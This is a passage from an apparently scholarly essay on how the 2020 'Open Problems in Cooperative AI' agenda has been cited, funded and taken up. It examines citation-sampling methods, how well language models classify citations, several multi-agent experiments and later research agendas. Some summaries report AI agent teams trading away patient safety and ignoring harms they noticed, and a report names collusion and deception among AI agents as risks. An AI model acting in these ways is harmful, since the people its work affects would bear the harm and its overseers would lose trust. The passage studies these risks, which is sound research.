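Comparing the four clusters is much harder. If 4 of the 120 papers take up a problem from one cluster, the share is 3.3% and the interval is about 1% to 8%. If 7 take up a problem from another cluster, the interval is about 3% to 12%. Chance alone could easily make one count nearly twice the other, since a fair coin tossed 11 times splits 7 to 4 or more unevenly in 55% of cases. Counts this small are therefore not enough to rank the clusters.

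The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. To estimate a share of about 15% to within three percentage points either way, the readers would need about 540 papers. If fewer papers than that cite the agenda, they can read every one, which would eliminate sampling error. They could still mislabel papers, and the count would still leave out papers missing from the indexes.

All of this applies only to random samples. Someone who reads papers because they are famous, free to download or obviously relevant can show that a kind of use exists and describe it well, but cannot calculate from those papers how common it is.

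### Language models as readers

A language model could label every citing paper in an afternoon. Trišović and colleagues used one to label about 1.4 million citations in 522,248 papers by whether scientists had only mentioned a foundation model, used it unchanged, or customized it by further training. They tried several methods, including giving OpenAI's GPT-4 models the whole paper, and got the best results by giving the smaller GPT-4.1-mini only three sentences of context.

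Counting every citation as a use would have overstated the use of foundation models by 160% over the last five years. The model's labels reduced that overstatement to 22%, but they overstated customization by 124%. The error was larger for customization because it is rare, and even a low error rate among the many papers in other categories produces many false cases of it.

This is worse for papers with many citing sentences. In hand-checked samples, GPT-4.1-mini misclassified 4.6% of background sentences as use or customization, and one such sentence was enough to count the whole paper as a user. If the errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences has a 38% chance of at least one such error. Trišović and colleagues estimated these false positives by hand for papers with different numbers of citing sentences, then subtracted them. A study of the agenda would have the same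 difficulty if it counted every paper in which a model found at least one problem citation.

Finer labels are harder for the models, as they are for people. Sudharsan and colleagues tested three models on their seven purposes, and the best, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8b, had a macro-F1 of 0.56. This score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies it wrongly. Rare labels count as much as common ones. Larger and newer models may well do better, but researchers should measure this on their own labels.

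Consistent labels are a poor substitute for such a check. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave GPT-5 one footnote from the 1975 article by Chubin and Moitra. The footnote credits Derek de Solla Price with introducing a distinction between "references" and "citations", and adds that Gilbert and Woolgar "reiterated" it. GPT-5 classed the citation of Gilbert and Woolgar as supplementary in all 30 runs. But Gilbert had argued in 1977 that the footnote could be a veiled reprimand, because he and Woolgar had introduced the distinction without crediting Price at that point. He did not insist on this reading. He argued that competent readers may disagree about a reference, so agreement on a label can hide a real ambiguity.

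Simons then gave GPT-5 the full texts and asked for other interpretations. Ninety runs produced 450 of them, which he sorted into 21 recurring ideas. The wording of the prompt affected which ideas appeared. GPT-5 never suggested that the footnote was there to point learners to introductory material unless the prompt mentioned references meant for students. With one version of the instructions, the footnote played down Gilbert and Woolgar's contribution in 11% of the interpretations. Adding examples of hidden criticism and rewritten histories raised that share to 24%. Simons tested only one footnote, chosen for its difficulty, so the results can't show how often prompts change labels in ordinary cases. They are still a good reason to try several prompts and to publish them with the results.

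If researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can correct its total. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a model labels 20% of citing papers as containing a problem citation. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it finds, is 0.7. Its specificity, the share of other papers that it correctly leaves out, is 0.9. The true rate is then

(0.20 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%.

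Among 1,000 papers, about 167 would contain a problem citation, and the model would find 117 of them. It would also wrongly label 83 of the other 833, for a total of 200 labeled papers. The corrected rate is close to the uncorrected one only because the 50 misses offset most of the 83 false labels. More than 40% of the papers on the model's list don't belong there, and the correction doesn't identify them.

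The correction also depends heavily on the specificity. If researchers estimated the specificity from 100 hand-labelled papers without a problem citation, and the model was right about 90, the 95% interval would be about 83% to 94%. The true rate could then be from about 5% to 22%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. For the agenda, a model would probably work better as a search tool. It could flag any passage that might be a problem citation, and people could read all of those, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many it missed.

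### Comparing 2021 with 2026

Language models also complicate comparisons over time, because authors now use them to write. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences in 2025 and hid each sentence with a citation. Six models read the sentences before and after the gap, wrote a replacement, and chose works to cite. Another model then classified each original and replacement as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or just mentioning it.

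In the human sentences, 19% of citations were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% in the models' versions. The models generally chose more highly cited works, especially when the sentence supported the cited work. For contrasting citations, they chose works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose. Citations of oneself or a direct co-author made up 7 to 10% of the human citations and less than 2% of the models'. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference to the shift in tone.

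In this experiment, the models worked alone, one sentence at a time. Real authors choose many of their own references and edit what a model drafts, so the effect on published papers may be much smaller. But the direction of the effect matters for the agenda, which was older and better known in its field by 2026 than in 2021. If models suggest it as a standard reference, passing mentions and motivational citations will increase, and problem citations will become a smaller share of the total even if just as many people work on the problems. The writing tools could also lower the share of self-citations even if the agenda has not reached new groups.

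A study can partly correct for this by reporting the number of problem citations for each year as well as their share, and by checking that the experiments address the problem, since good wording can't change what was tested. It can also ask the same questions about another research agenda from 2020. If passing mentions of both agendas grew at the same rate, the cause is more likely to be new writing habits, or a growing literature, than anything particular to cooperative AI. References from recent years also need a closer check for mistakes. Liu and colleagues could match 87% of the human references to a real publication, but only 40 to 82% of those from the models, partly because the models had invented some.

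## Papers that cite the agenda for motivation or for its vocabulary

Many authors cite the 2020 agenda without taking a particular problem from it. They cite it to say that cooperation matters, or they borrow its terms and headings. Six papers from 2024 to 2026, which are not a random sample, illustrate both uses. None shares an author with the agenda, although some of the groups behind them have looser links to it.

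### Citations that support a general claim

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) mentions the agenda once, in its survey of related work. It cites the agenda and three other works, including the *Nature* comment, for "a separate line of work" on cooperation between AI agents. The sentence would make the same point without the agenda and doesn't claim that cooperation is important, so this is a passing mention rather than a motivational citation.

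Their own question is whether a team of language-model agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. Treating 27 and discharging the rest costs $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice.

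Teams of one manager and eight programmers sacrificed safety more often. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap varied widely between tasks, and on a news recommender the same model's safety score fell by only 3 points. Team members were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harm they had noticed, and these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and give everyone a written safety specification.

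Srinivasan and colleagues trace this idea to bystander experiments from 1968 and to sociological work on the *Challenger* disaster. A rule that gives one member authority over the others' work is also an institution in the agenda's sense, so by subject the paper could almost belong to the institutions cluster. But its citation of the agenda doesn't suggest that the idea came from there.

Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, also cite the agenda once, but in their introduction and for a stronger claim. To motivate their work, they write that a team's results depend on its members' "cooperative behavior", and cite the agenda together with a survey that three of them co-wrote. They then give their own definition of cooperation, as the process by which agents communicate, plan and act to jointly satisfy a task's constraints. For example, a heavy block moves only if enough agents stand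 beside it and push at the same time.

They tested 36 combinations of game, model, team size and communication method, with five runs of each, and no part of this design depends on the agenda. In a game about gathering resources, three agents running on GPT-5.4 scored 809 on average when they didn't communicate, 267 when a leader coordinated them, and 182 when they spoke in turn. The game had a time limit, and talking used up time. For six agents running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the average rose from 87 to 142 with a leader, but the scores varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

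*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) cites the agenda in its first sentence, in support of the claim that research on resilience is essential because disturbances threaten collective outcomes. The agenda is reference 1 only because the list follows the order of citation. The agenda is an odd source for this claim, since its subject is cooperation in general. Its closest passage is probably the one on pandemic preparedness.

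Two of the other three mentions are citations for the claim that communication helps groups to coordinate. In one of them, the researchers explain that they tested communication because earlier studies had found it important. The agenda is one of four works they cite for this, so it supports the study's main comparison, though the other three could have done so alone.

The experiment used Commons Harvest, a game from DeepMind's Melting Pot collection of multi-agent tests. Players gather apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby, and taking a tree's last apple destroys the tree. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents played with and without communication, alongside a program that harvested greedily. The researchers also removed apples at random, in nine scenarios of increasing severity. They scored each group on how many apples and trees remained, how equally players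 shared the apples, and how long they waited between apples.

People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents and did well even without communication. Communication helped the agents considerably, but not enough to match people. However, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared every group with the same undisturbed baseline. A group that harvests sparingly in calm conditions will therefore also score well after a disturbance, so part of the human lead may come from ordinary restraint rather than an ability to recover.

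The last mention is the most specific. Few messages from either people or agents proposed a joint plan or an agreement. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues write that shared plans, joint commitments and cooperative norms "remain open problems for artificial agents", and cite only the agenda. The agenda lists these problems, but the researchers only counted the messages that proposed plans or agreements and didn't try to make agents better at reaching agreements, so this is not a problem citation. The agenda is also from 2020, so it is weak evidence that the problems were still open in December 2025.

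### Citations that borrow headings or terms

Li's (2024) survey, *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, borrows the most from the agenda. It covers 134 articles on systems in which people and learning agents work together. One section has four parts, headed "Understanding", "Communication", "Commitments" and "Institutions", a division Li credits to Dafoe and colleagues. Li also adopts the agenda's six types of cooperating parties, which range from two people working together to whole organisations.

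The survey offers designers a five-step "map". They first choose a general pattern of collaboration, then its level and the parties, then the capabilities each party needs, then a way of interacting, and finally an algorithm. The third step and part of the second come from the agenda.

In 2021, Li and co-authors published a simpler model with three perspectives: the human, the AI agent and the design pattern. Li writes that this model lacked collaborative levels, parties and capabilities, so the new survey adds a section on capabilities, which takes its structure from the agenda. Without the agenda, Li would have had to find another structure for that section or leave it out, which makes this a framework citation.

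Some of the borrowed headings fit the field better than others. Under institutions, Li lists multi-agent planning, automatic auctions and vehicle path-finding, which have little to do with a person training a learning agent. The agenda's discussion of communication has subsections on common ground, bandwidth and latency, teaching, and mixed motives. Li keeps only the first two headings, so the survey has no heading for deception or negotiation between parties with conflicting interests. Li does note that people may hide their opinions and that some promises are not credible.

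*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón et al., 2024) cites the agenda four times, twice in the introduction and twice in the discussion. The citations in the introduction are fairly general. One follows a paragraph that closely paraphrases the agenda's call for research on social intelligence, and the other accompanies the phrase "joint welfare", which is borrowed from the agenda.

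In their experiment, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also played Commons Harvest. An agent can fire a beam that removes another player for five steps. This is the only direct way to stop someone who is taking too many apples. The researchers told some groups to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and gave the rest no personality. They ran each version ten times.

The cooperative groups collected the fewest apples, and the groups without a personality collected the most. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the cooperative agents' reluctance to attack. These agents seem to have acted as if "cooperative" meant peaceful. The agenda uses the word more broadly, and cooperation in its sense can include punishing people who break a norm. In another version, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two then aimed 86% of their attacks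 at Pedro.

Mosquera and colleagues bring in the agenda's four capabilities to explain what their agents lacked. They summarise them accurately, then propose a new design with four additions:

- a module for understanding the world and other agents
- a module for asking questions and making agreements
- a "constitution" of common rules
- a reputation system that scores whether agents keep their agreements

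The agenda clearly shaped this proposal but had no visible effect on the experiment. The researchers postponed building the new design.

Four of them later co-wrote the 2025 study of resilience, in which GPT-4 agents could make agreements and store them in memory, much as the second module was meant to allow. The study doesn't connect this feature with the agenda's four-part division, and it describes no constitution or reputation system. Google funded both projects. Since the two papers come largely from one group in Bogotá, they are weaker evidence of the agenda's spread than two unrelated papers would be.

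*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses agents that act on behalf of different people. It cites the agenda once, in the introduction, together with a 1997 article, for the idea of a "cooperation problem", in which the agents fail to work well together. The paper distinguishes this from a *control* problem, in which an agent fails to serve its own principal (the person it acts for). A diagram shows control with vertical arrows and cooperation with horizontal ones. The agenda uses the same image for alignment and cooperation, but the paper doesn't credit the agenda for it.

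They define what they need mathematically, including a measure of how well a group cooperates. Suppose that each agent always makes its best reply to the others. Let *w*₀ be the players' average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium and *w*\* the highest average payoff they could reach. A group that achieves an average payoff of

*w*₀ + δ(*w*\* − *w*₀)

has a collective capability of δ, which lies between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the agenda's payoffs, mutual defection gives an average of 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. Agents who average 0.5 therefore have a capability of 0.5. The measure ignores how they managed it, "be it through commitments, communications, norms, institutions, or more exotic schemes". That list contains three of the agenda's four headings, again without credit.

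Sourbut and colleagues also prove that in some two-player games, the only equilibrium loses almost all of the welfare the principals could have had, even though both agents serve their principals perfectly. This is a precise version of the agenda's reason for treating cooperation separately from alignment. In simulations with random games, the principals' welfare rose with both alignment and capability, but capability was much harder to estimate from the agents' behaviour.

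This barely counts as a framework citation, because the 1997 article could have supported the term and the definitions are new. But the paper's subject is closer to the agenda's central idea than the subjects of the other five are, and its authors had other connections to the field. Hammond was later first author of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which Hughes, Larson and Leibo co-wrote.

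### Ritual, or a common language?

A sceptic would say that most of these citations are made out of habit, so counting them would not reveal much about the agenda's influence. *Aligning AI Teams*, *COOP²*, the resilience study and the paper on delegation games mention the agenda seven times in all, six of them in a bracket with other works. None of the experiments would need to change if the agenda had never existed, except possibly in the choice to test communication. Authors who want to say that cooperation matters have to cite something, and a long paper with "cooperative AI" in its title is a convenient choice.

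On the more favourable reading, Li and Mosquera and colleagues served the agenda's own aim of establishing a common vocabulary.

Some of the agenda's language also appears in later papers without a citation, so a count of citations would miss it. Mosquera and colleagues write that Melting Pot's games emphasise "non-trivial, learnable, and measurable cooperation", and credit the Melting Pot paper. The same adjectives appear in the agenda's call for training environments. Leibo and Graepel, who co-wrote the agenda, helped to create Melting Pot, so the phrase probably spread through their later work.

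A common vocabulary is useful only if people mean roughly the same thing by it, so the next table compares how the six papers use the word "cooperation" and whether the parties' interests can conflict in each.

| Paper | What cooperation amounts to | Can interests conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Agents work towards a shared goal | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Agents jointly satisfy a task's constraints | No, they share one score |
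| Li | People and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses | Sometimes, but this gets little attention |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | A group protects its collective well-being | Yes |
| Mosquera and colleagues | Agents act to improve their joint welfare | Yes |
| Sourbut and colleagues | Agents reach outcomes with high total welfare | Yes, and the degree is measured |

All six uses fit the agenda's definition, which includes situations of pure common interest. But Dafoe and colleagues expected much research to study those situations anyway, and wanted more work on mixed motives, "where problems of trust, deception, and commitment arise". Those problems hardly come up in the first three papers, which use the word for the kind of research that Dafoe and colleagues had least reason to encourage.

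The difference matters when comparing results. Yang and colleagues found that communication lowered the scores of their strongest model, while Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues found that it made language-model agents more resilient. The agents had different incentives in the two studies, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Yang's agents shared one score and lost time by talking. In Commons Harvest, the setting Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used, each agent gathered its own apples while a greedy program stripped the trees, so the agents had more to gain from agreeing on restraint. Readers could spot this difference by using one of the agenda's own distinctions, how far the parties' interests agree. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues call their setting mixed-motive, but Yang and colleagues don't classify theirs in these terms.

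A staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation also found the field's central term confusing. In their EA Forum post, *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, they complain of "contradicting definitions" and list six that they had collected while preparing for their job interview. After almost a year in the job, they still had no final definition, and they concluded that the field was so new that people working in it did not agree on one.

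All six quoted definitions match wording in the agenda. Four of them come from a passage about the field's objectives and goals, and they don't contradict one another. The other two, the definition by joint welfare and a looser one a few pages later, are inconsistent with each other, so the agenda's own wording contributed to the vagueness its authors had warned against. In a later comment, the staff member says they would now put more emphasis on mixed motives. That would place *COOP²* and *Aligning AI Teams* at the edge of the field, although the 2020 definition includes them.

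The same post lists and clearly explains understanding, communication, commitment, and norms and institutions. The staff member worries that these abilities could also serve deception and extortion, but doesn't question what the terms mean. Li and Mosquera and colleagues also used the terms without difficulty. Later writers have evidently found the agenda's headings easier to adopt than its definition of cooperation.

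Borrowed vocabulary should therefore probably count as uptake when the terms organise part of a paper and keep their meaning. Mosquera and colleagues use the terms this way in their discussion and proposed design, and Li mostly does too, despite dropping the heading for mixed motives. The term "cooperation" alone is not enough evidence of uptake, because researchers used it long before 2020 and still use it for quite different situations.

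## Lasting results and adoption of the programme

This section distinguishes two kinds of success. A *sustained result* is a finding or method on a problem the 2020 agenda names that later work, including work by other groups, tests, uses or improves. *Programmatic uptake* is the adoption of the agenda's name and aims in funding, workshops, contests, courses and further agendas. Uptake can occur without sustained results, because researchers can adopt the agenda's vocabulary without solving any of its problems, and funders can pay for research that produces nothing later work uses.

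### Tests that can fail

A sustained result has to pass all four of these tests.

| Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Someone states a finding or method on a problem the agenda names | The paper only calls for more research on the problem |
| Later papers test it, use it or improve it | They mention it only as related work |
| At least one of those papers comes from an independent group | Every follow-up is by the agenda's authors, their collaborators on the result, or people the programme paid to do it |
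| Progress shows on some measure | Nobody can say whether the latest version is better than the first |

The measure could be a score or, for a theorem, the range of games it covers. A proof that some approach can't work would also qualify if others rely on it. None of the tests covers whether the agenda prompted the work, which is harder to determine.

Adoption of the programme is much easier to show than lasting results. It requires only that someone commit money, time or teaching to an activity whose description uses "cooperative AI" in roughly the agenda's sense or names the agenda as a source. Funders can count grants as soon as they award them, and contest organisers can count entries as they arrive. These totals can therefore grow every year even if agents get no better at keeping promises or spotting lies, and unsolved problems may attract more money than solved ones.

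### Money, contests and people

The programme's main institution is the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). The table combines the foundation's original $15 million with figures from its list of grants, its 2026 call for proposals, and *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025).

| Date | Activity | Size |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2021 | Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million |
| 2021–2025 | Grant for FOCAL, a new game theory laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 |
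| 2021–2023 | Grant for FLAIR, a new machine learning laboratory at Oxford | £166,370 |
| 2023 | Melting Pot contest | 117 teams, 672 submissions |
| 2024 | Concordia contest | 197 participants, 878 submissions |
| 2024 | New PhD fellowship programme | 16 fellows from 150 applications |
| 2024 | All new grants that year | £657,000 |
| June 2026 | Call for research on multi-agent safety, with partners | Up to $10 million |

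The Cooperative AI Foundation's list from December 2024 has twelve grants, and the nine in dollars total about $2.7 million. Several match problems on the agenda's list, and the four below cover one cluster each. Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 to define intention, including one agent's beliefs about another's intentions. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 to study negotiation and deception in language models. A Harvard project on how a leader can commit to a strategy that makes others cooperate received $140,000, and another on using voting theory to combine a group's preferences received $233,264. In 2025 the foundation also funded research at Uppsala University on measuring how well AI systems can coerce, a question from the agenda's section on downsides.

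Funding has gone to specific named problems as well as to cooperative AI as a general label, which is stronger evidence of adoption than a workshop title. The grants are still evidence of adoption rather than results, because grant descriptions cover only what researchers intend to find out.

The foundation counts 117 teams for the Melting Pot contest, while *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the results, counts 23. The smaller number probably covers only teams whose agents reached the evaluation. For the Concordia contest, which had 197 participants, Smith and colleagues report agents from 25 teams. The larger figures are a fair measure of interest, but the smaller ones are a better guide to how much research was done.

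Training in cooperative AI has also grown. The Cooperative AI Foundation has announced new PhD fellows for 2025 and 2026, and in June 2026 it reported that Africa's first fellowship in the field had ended. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) cover the agenda's four clusters, but they are weak evidence of its spread because Kate Larson, one of its co-authors, works there. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to the foundation, because another co-author, Thore Graepel, joined its board in October 2025.

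In March 2025 Tilli, who directs the foundation's grants, wrote that many funded projects had not ended and that it was "still early to draw conclusions about their long-term impact". The impact report therefore mostly described activities and the reasons for expecting them to work. Its early evidence of success was largely self-reported. For example, 74% of those at the 2024 summer school said it had made them more interested in a career in the field. It was reasonable to say that it was too early to judge the 2024 grants, but less so for FLAIR's, which had ended in 2023.

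### The 2026 call

In June 2026 the foundation and three partners invited proposals for grants of up to $1 million each. The partners, named in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, are a philanthropic funder, an AI laboratory and a British government research agency. Applicants could propose work in four areas:

- realistic test environments
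- the behaviour of large networks of agents
- protocols for identity, reputation and commitment
- oversight and control of deployed agents

Reputation and commitment come directly from the list in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which also called for environments for measuring cooperation. The other two areas have little connection to that paper. The funding call's longer description, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, cites three recent papers as its inspiration. It lists the 2020 agenda further down, as one of 13 earlier works that those papers build on.

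The call only just passes the test for uptake, by naming the agenda as a source. The organisation that the agenda helped to create has shifted its emphasis from making agents better at cooperating to preventing harm when many of them interact. A critic could call this drift, but it may equally be the right response for a research programme when companies start to deploy agents in large numbers, which hardly anyone was doing in 2020.

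### Two later agendas

Two research agendas that cite the 2020 agenda show the shift more clearly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) cites it once, in the introduction, as a source for the aim of designing cooperative AI. Conitzer leads FOCAL, and he and Oesterheld thank the foundation for its support.

They first show why aligning each agent with human goals isn't enough. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so people receive the lower of the two, *q*. Each agent also values *q*, but gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then has a reason to go to 5, and so on down to 0, where each gets 2 and neither gains by moving up alone. This is the only equilibrium,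 even though each agent's payoff is always within 4 of what people want. With more quality levels and the same bonus, this difference becomes as small as one likes relative to what is at stake.

The rest of their agenda covers six ways agents might still cooperate: repeated play, step-by-step disarmament, reasoning about copies of oneself, reading each other's code, uncertainty about whether one is a simulation, and better selection among equilibria. Most of these appear in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", though often only in passing. Its entry on disarmament drew on Conitzer's earlier work, citing a 2017 paper he co-wrote.

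The simulation problem is new. Suppose an opponent may run a copy of an agent to see what it will do. An agent that suspects it is such a copy has a reason to behave well, because the opponent will respond to what it sees. Philosophers disagree about how likely the agent should think this is. Suppose the agent always acts once for real, and in half of cases the opponent simulates it once beforehand. Some philosophers say that an agent about to act should assign a probability of 1/2 to there being no simulation. Others say 1/3, since two typical cases contain three occasions for acting, and only one of those belongs to the case without a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that either answer can lead to good decisions if the agent combines it with the right decision theory. Questions like this are narrower than most of the 2020 entries, and it is clearer what would count as an answer.

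By contrast, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 authors, has a much broader scope. It sorts failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't, like firms fixing prices. Seven risk factors, such as private information and weak commitments, can contribute to any of the three.

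The next table compares the two later agendas with the 2020 list. Its entries for the 2025 report follow that report's own overview of risks and research directions.

| 2020 problem | Conitzer and Oesterheld | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predict other agents; recursive beliefs | Recast for agents that can read or simulate each other | Keep, as modelling other agents |
| Learn preferences | Drop | Leave single-agent alignment out of scope |
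| Common ground | Drop | Keep, for agents that talk in ordinary language |
| Teaching | Drop | No heading |
| Honest communication and negotiation | Drop | Keep, as deception and bargaining |
| Commitments | Keep, with code as the main device | Keep, but also propose limits on commitment |
| Norms | Drop | Keep |
| Voting rules | Drop | No heading |

Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report gives collusion more emphasis than "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" did. They write that, unlike earlier agendas, theirs also covers collusion, but the 2020 paper already had a subsection on exclusion and collusion, with price-fixing algorithms among the examples. It treated collusion as a side effect of progress, while the 2025 report makes it one of three main problems. The treatment of commitment has changed in a similar way. Dafoe and colleagues mostly wanted more commitment, though they knew that it makes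 threats credible. The 2025 list of directions includes "Limiting Commitment Power" and keeping people in the loop.

Researchers also disagree about which cooperation problems will be solved without dedicated research. The *Nature* comment argued that cooperative intelligence probably wouldn't emerge as a by-product of other research. Hammond and colleagues expect that more capable AI will tend to fix miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion may get worse.

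Besides its list, the report includes some new experiments. In one, the researchers trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Under these rules, drivers pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This meets the first test for a sustained result, because it is a stated finding about conventions and the failure rate could serve as a measure. But the researchers had taught the two models incompatible rules, so failure was close to guaranteed. The interesting follow-up would be to develop a method that lets such agents notice the mismatch in time, and to have an independent group try it.

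The groups that write these agendas may not be independent of one another. The 2025 report shares three authors with the 2020 agenda and two, Conitzer and Oesterheld, with the 2023 one. At least seven people on the foundation's December 2024 grant list, including Conitzer, helped to write the 2025 report. It is useful for a community to refine its own plans, but these three agendas have overlapping authors and shouldn't count as three separate endorsements.

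### What influential agendas have offered

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) gives some idea of what separates an agenda that others act on from one that they only cite. It covers 191 papers submitted to the position tracks of two large machine learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by their main claim and classed 143 (74.9%) as "reformist", meaning that they propose to improve an existing practice. Only 33 proposed a new direction. A person who labelled the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 81% of them.

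The three then compared these papers with a handful of well-known ones from 2012 to 2022 that had changed what the field worked on. Those papers typically supplied something that others could build on, test or contest, such as a benchmark or a set of experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is the closest to the 2020 agenda. It describes five kinds of problem in prose and proposes experiments for each. Dafoe and colleagues listed more problems but offered fewer experiments that a reader could start immediately.

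This comparison is suggestive at best. Yang, Li and Liu chose the famous papers by hand because they had succeeded. Plenty of forgotten papers also came with a benchmark, and without a sample of those, nobody can tell how much the benchmark helped. The study does suggest that one failing of the 2020 agenda is common. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" never named an outcome that would prove its bet wrong, and only one of the 191 position papers did so explicitly.

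### Is a contest benchmark a result?

The Melting Pot contest is the obvious candidate for something the agenda can build on, but it is also the hardest case to classify as a result or as adoption. An event with prizes and a grant of $134,175 clearly counts as adoption, but the contest also produced test scenarios, scores and published analyses that others can reuse. On the contest's NeurIPS page, the organisers hoped that Melting Pot would be "a clear benchmark to drive progress on Cooperative AI".

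The contest addresses a problem listed in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which is whether agents can carry norms and cooperative habits over to partners they have never met. Entrants trained their agents on known games. The organisers then tested the agents in 51 new scenarios with unfamiliar co-players and scored each entry by the average reward its agents earned, scaled so that 1 matched the best of the earlier baseline agents and 0 the worst.

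An agent could raise its contest score without getting better at cooperating. The winning entry followed fixed rules written for particular games. Tešić and colleagues estimated separate abilities for each entry, using a statistical model in which success becomes more likely as an ability exceeds what a scenario demands. They found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that demanded no cooperative ability, and that some entries with lower scores seemed to be better cooperators.

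The organisers deserve credit for publishing the reanalysis, since at least four of its five authors had also worked on the contest report, *Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* also argues for looking at measures besides average reward.

Other researchers use Melting Pot, but reusing the software doesn't by itself mean adopting the research programme. *CoDreamer* (2024) presents agents that learn to predict their surroundings and send each other messages, and reports that they beat a standard method on four Melting Pot games. However, it leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners and gives all agents a single reward, the sum of their individual rewards. This removes the conflict of interest, because an agent gains nothing by taking from another. Both choices were sensible for a paper about prediction and communication,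 but they removed the parts of Melting Pot that bear on cooperation with strangers whose interests differ.

For the benchmark to become a lasting result, an independent group would have to keep the unfamiliar partners and separate rewards, and compare its agents with published scores. The agents would have to beat those scores in the scenarios that require cooperation, and a hard-coded policy would have to do badly there. Ideally, a second group would then improve on the first group's results. A paper that met these conditions would be much stronger evidence of a lasting result than papers that use the games for other purposes.

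The Concordia contest, held a year later with language-model agents, fixed part of the problem by rewarding agents only where they could find mutual gains. Smith and colleagues cite the 2020 agenda once, for the view that a test of cooperative intelligence needs varied partners, incentives and roles. The average entry scored 0.426 out of 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that tries to act rationally. Several teams reported much better results on the practice scenarios than in the final test, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice set. All entries ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents could do by late 2026. But they could be compared with newer agents' scores on the same 14 final scenarios, and the change would be the kind of evidence the fourth test requires, provided that the scenarios haven't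 leaked into the training data.

### The case for crediting the programme itself

Supporters of the programme can fairly object that the four tests are too demanding for a field that began in 2020. Results need people, salaries and shared test problems, which somebody has to organise first. FLAIR used its grant to hire its first postdoctoral researcher. Teams exposed the weakness in Melting Pot's scoring by competing hard enough to exploit it, which a paper proposing the benchmark could not have done. Contests also bring in outsiders. Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, first author of the study of resilience in Commons Harvest, is among the Concordia participants whom the organisers single out for notable contributions. Dafoe and colleagues set out to start conversations between scattered fields, so a working foundation with fellows and summer schools is part of what they were aiming for.

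Most of this is right, and it is a good reason to report uptake as an achievement in itself. A list of problems written by a dozen academics rarely leads to a foundation that funds work on them. But the argument that uptake is a precondition for results is weaker, because game theorists made steady progress on programs that read each other's code well before the foundation existed. Conitzer and Oesterheld recount that the earliest such programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, and that by 2019 there was a simple one without this restriction. Several independent groups did that work, with a visible measure of progress but no programme called cooperative AI. Funding and contests aren't strictly necessary for such results and don't guarantee them, but they probably make them more frequent, especially in experimental work that needs large teams and computing power.

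The earliest grants are the fairest test of whether the programme has produced lasting results. FLAIR's grant ended in 2023 and FOCAL's was due to end in 2025, so other laboratories have had at least some time to use their work. The PhD fellows and the winners of the 2026 call will need several more years before their work can be judged.

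## Citing papers on understanding and communication

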